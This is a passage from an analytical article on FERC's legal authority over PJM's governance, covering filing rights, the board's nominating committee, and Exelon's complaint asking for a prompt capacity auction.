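The main obstacle to Swett's threat is *California Independent System Operator v. FERC*, a 2004 D.C. Circuit decision. After California's electricity crisis, the state let its governor appoint the grid operator's board. FERC thought the board was no longer independent and in 2002 ordered the grid operator to replace it through a process FERC had designed.

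FERC relied on section 206, which lets it correct unlawful "practices" that affect rates. The court held that choosing a company's directors was not such a practice. A broader reading would have let FERC claim power over almost any corporate decision that might eventually affect a price. *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era* (Welton 2022) quotes the court's conclusion that FERC had "no authority" to order a utility "to replace its governing board".

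The Supreme Court later drew on this decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, when it limited FERC's authority to practices that directly affect wholesale rates. FERC therefore could not dismiss PJM's board members or appoint their successors.

The court in the California case left FERC another remedy, which was to stop recognizing the company as an independent grid operator. That would be a weak threat against PJM, because FERC wants a stronger operator for the region and has no replacement ready.

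### What FERC might still be able to order

Harvard's Ari Peskoe thinks FERC has more room to change PJM's governance than the California case suggests. In *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (2026), he concludes that FERC can use its authority over transmission governance to reallocate filing rights and adjust the nominating committee.

The case for changing filing rights is fairly strong, at least where the members' veto limits PJM. Filing rights determine who can propose wholesale rates and rules, so they are much closer to FERC's ordinary work than the choice of directors is. Ending the veto would also be consistent with *Atlantic City*, because PJM is a utility and would gain more freedom to file. Taking away the transmission owners' rights over their own rates would conflict with that ruling.

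FERC would have to find the existing arrangement unlawful under section 206. It rejected PJM's 2024 request for control of the planning rules. According to Chandler, it did so because the request included unnecessary changes that would have weakened PJM's independence. A simpler request might succeed, especially with evidence that the veto had delayed needed reforms.

It is less clear whether FERC could change the nominating committee. The committee's rules are in the Operating Agreement, which FERC regulates, and PJM's members would still make the final choice of board members if FERC added seats for states on the committee. But opponents could argue that FERC was indirectly trying to influence who sits on the board. The more an order determined who could win a board seat, the more it would resemble the order the D.C. Circuit struck down.

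Giving states a right to make PJM file their proposals may be even harder. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, argued in Utility Dive that a 1984 ruling, *Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities v. FERC*, forbids it. Massachusetts had ordered a utility to file a rate change. FERC rejected the filing because section 205 covers only changes a utility proposes itself, and the court agreed. Kelliher thinks FERC should reject such filings even if PJM consents to share its rights.

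Other grid operators already have such arrangements. Kelliher voted for the Southwest Power Pool's in 2004 and now regrets it. He knows of no court that has reviewed such an arrangement. Chandler disagrees with him about voluntary sharing and says nothing in the law prevents PJM's board from agreeing to it.

A voluntary agreement would be safer than an order, since PJM could at least say it had chosen to file the states' proposals. Its right to refuse on reliability grounds would also help, although the board would still sometimes file rules it opposed.

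FERC also could not turn the members' package into the consumer advocates' version if PJM filed it under section 205, because the *NRG* ruling would limit FERC to minor changes. Larger changes would require a section 206 case. Swett's September deadline was useful partly because an agreement would have avoided such a case.

### Exelon takes its own case to FERC

While the governance dispute continued, the utility company Exelon, one of PJM's largest members, asked FERC on November 3 to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). A prompt auction takes place shortly before the delivery year, instead of the three years ahead that PJM's design calls for.

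A later auction would let PJM use a more reliable demand forecast, so it would be less likely to buy capacity for data centers that never open. Utilities can remove thousands of megawatts of this expected demand from their forecasts within a few months.

A prompt auction has a disadvantage: it is held just before the power is needed, so a developer cannot build a large plant in response to it. The developer would have to invest based on a private contract or the prices it expected in future auctions. PJM's own paper on market reform listed long-term forward commitments as one of three possible paths, according to Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*. A prompt auction would not provide those commitments, though they could coexist with it.

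PJM's board could propose a prompt auction under section 205, but Exelon has to use section 206 and prove that the current timing is unlawful. If Exelon succeeds, FERC could impose the change without the support of PJM's board or members.

Chandler warned FERC in July against encouraging "sore losers" who lobby regulators after failing to win support inside PJM. But members need a way to challenge an unlawful rule that the board will not change. None of the governance proposals would remove that option, because section 206 gives it to Exelon by law.
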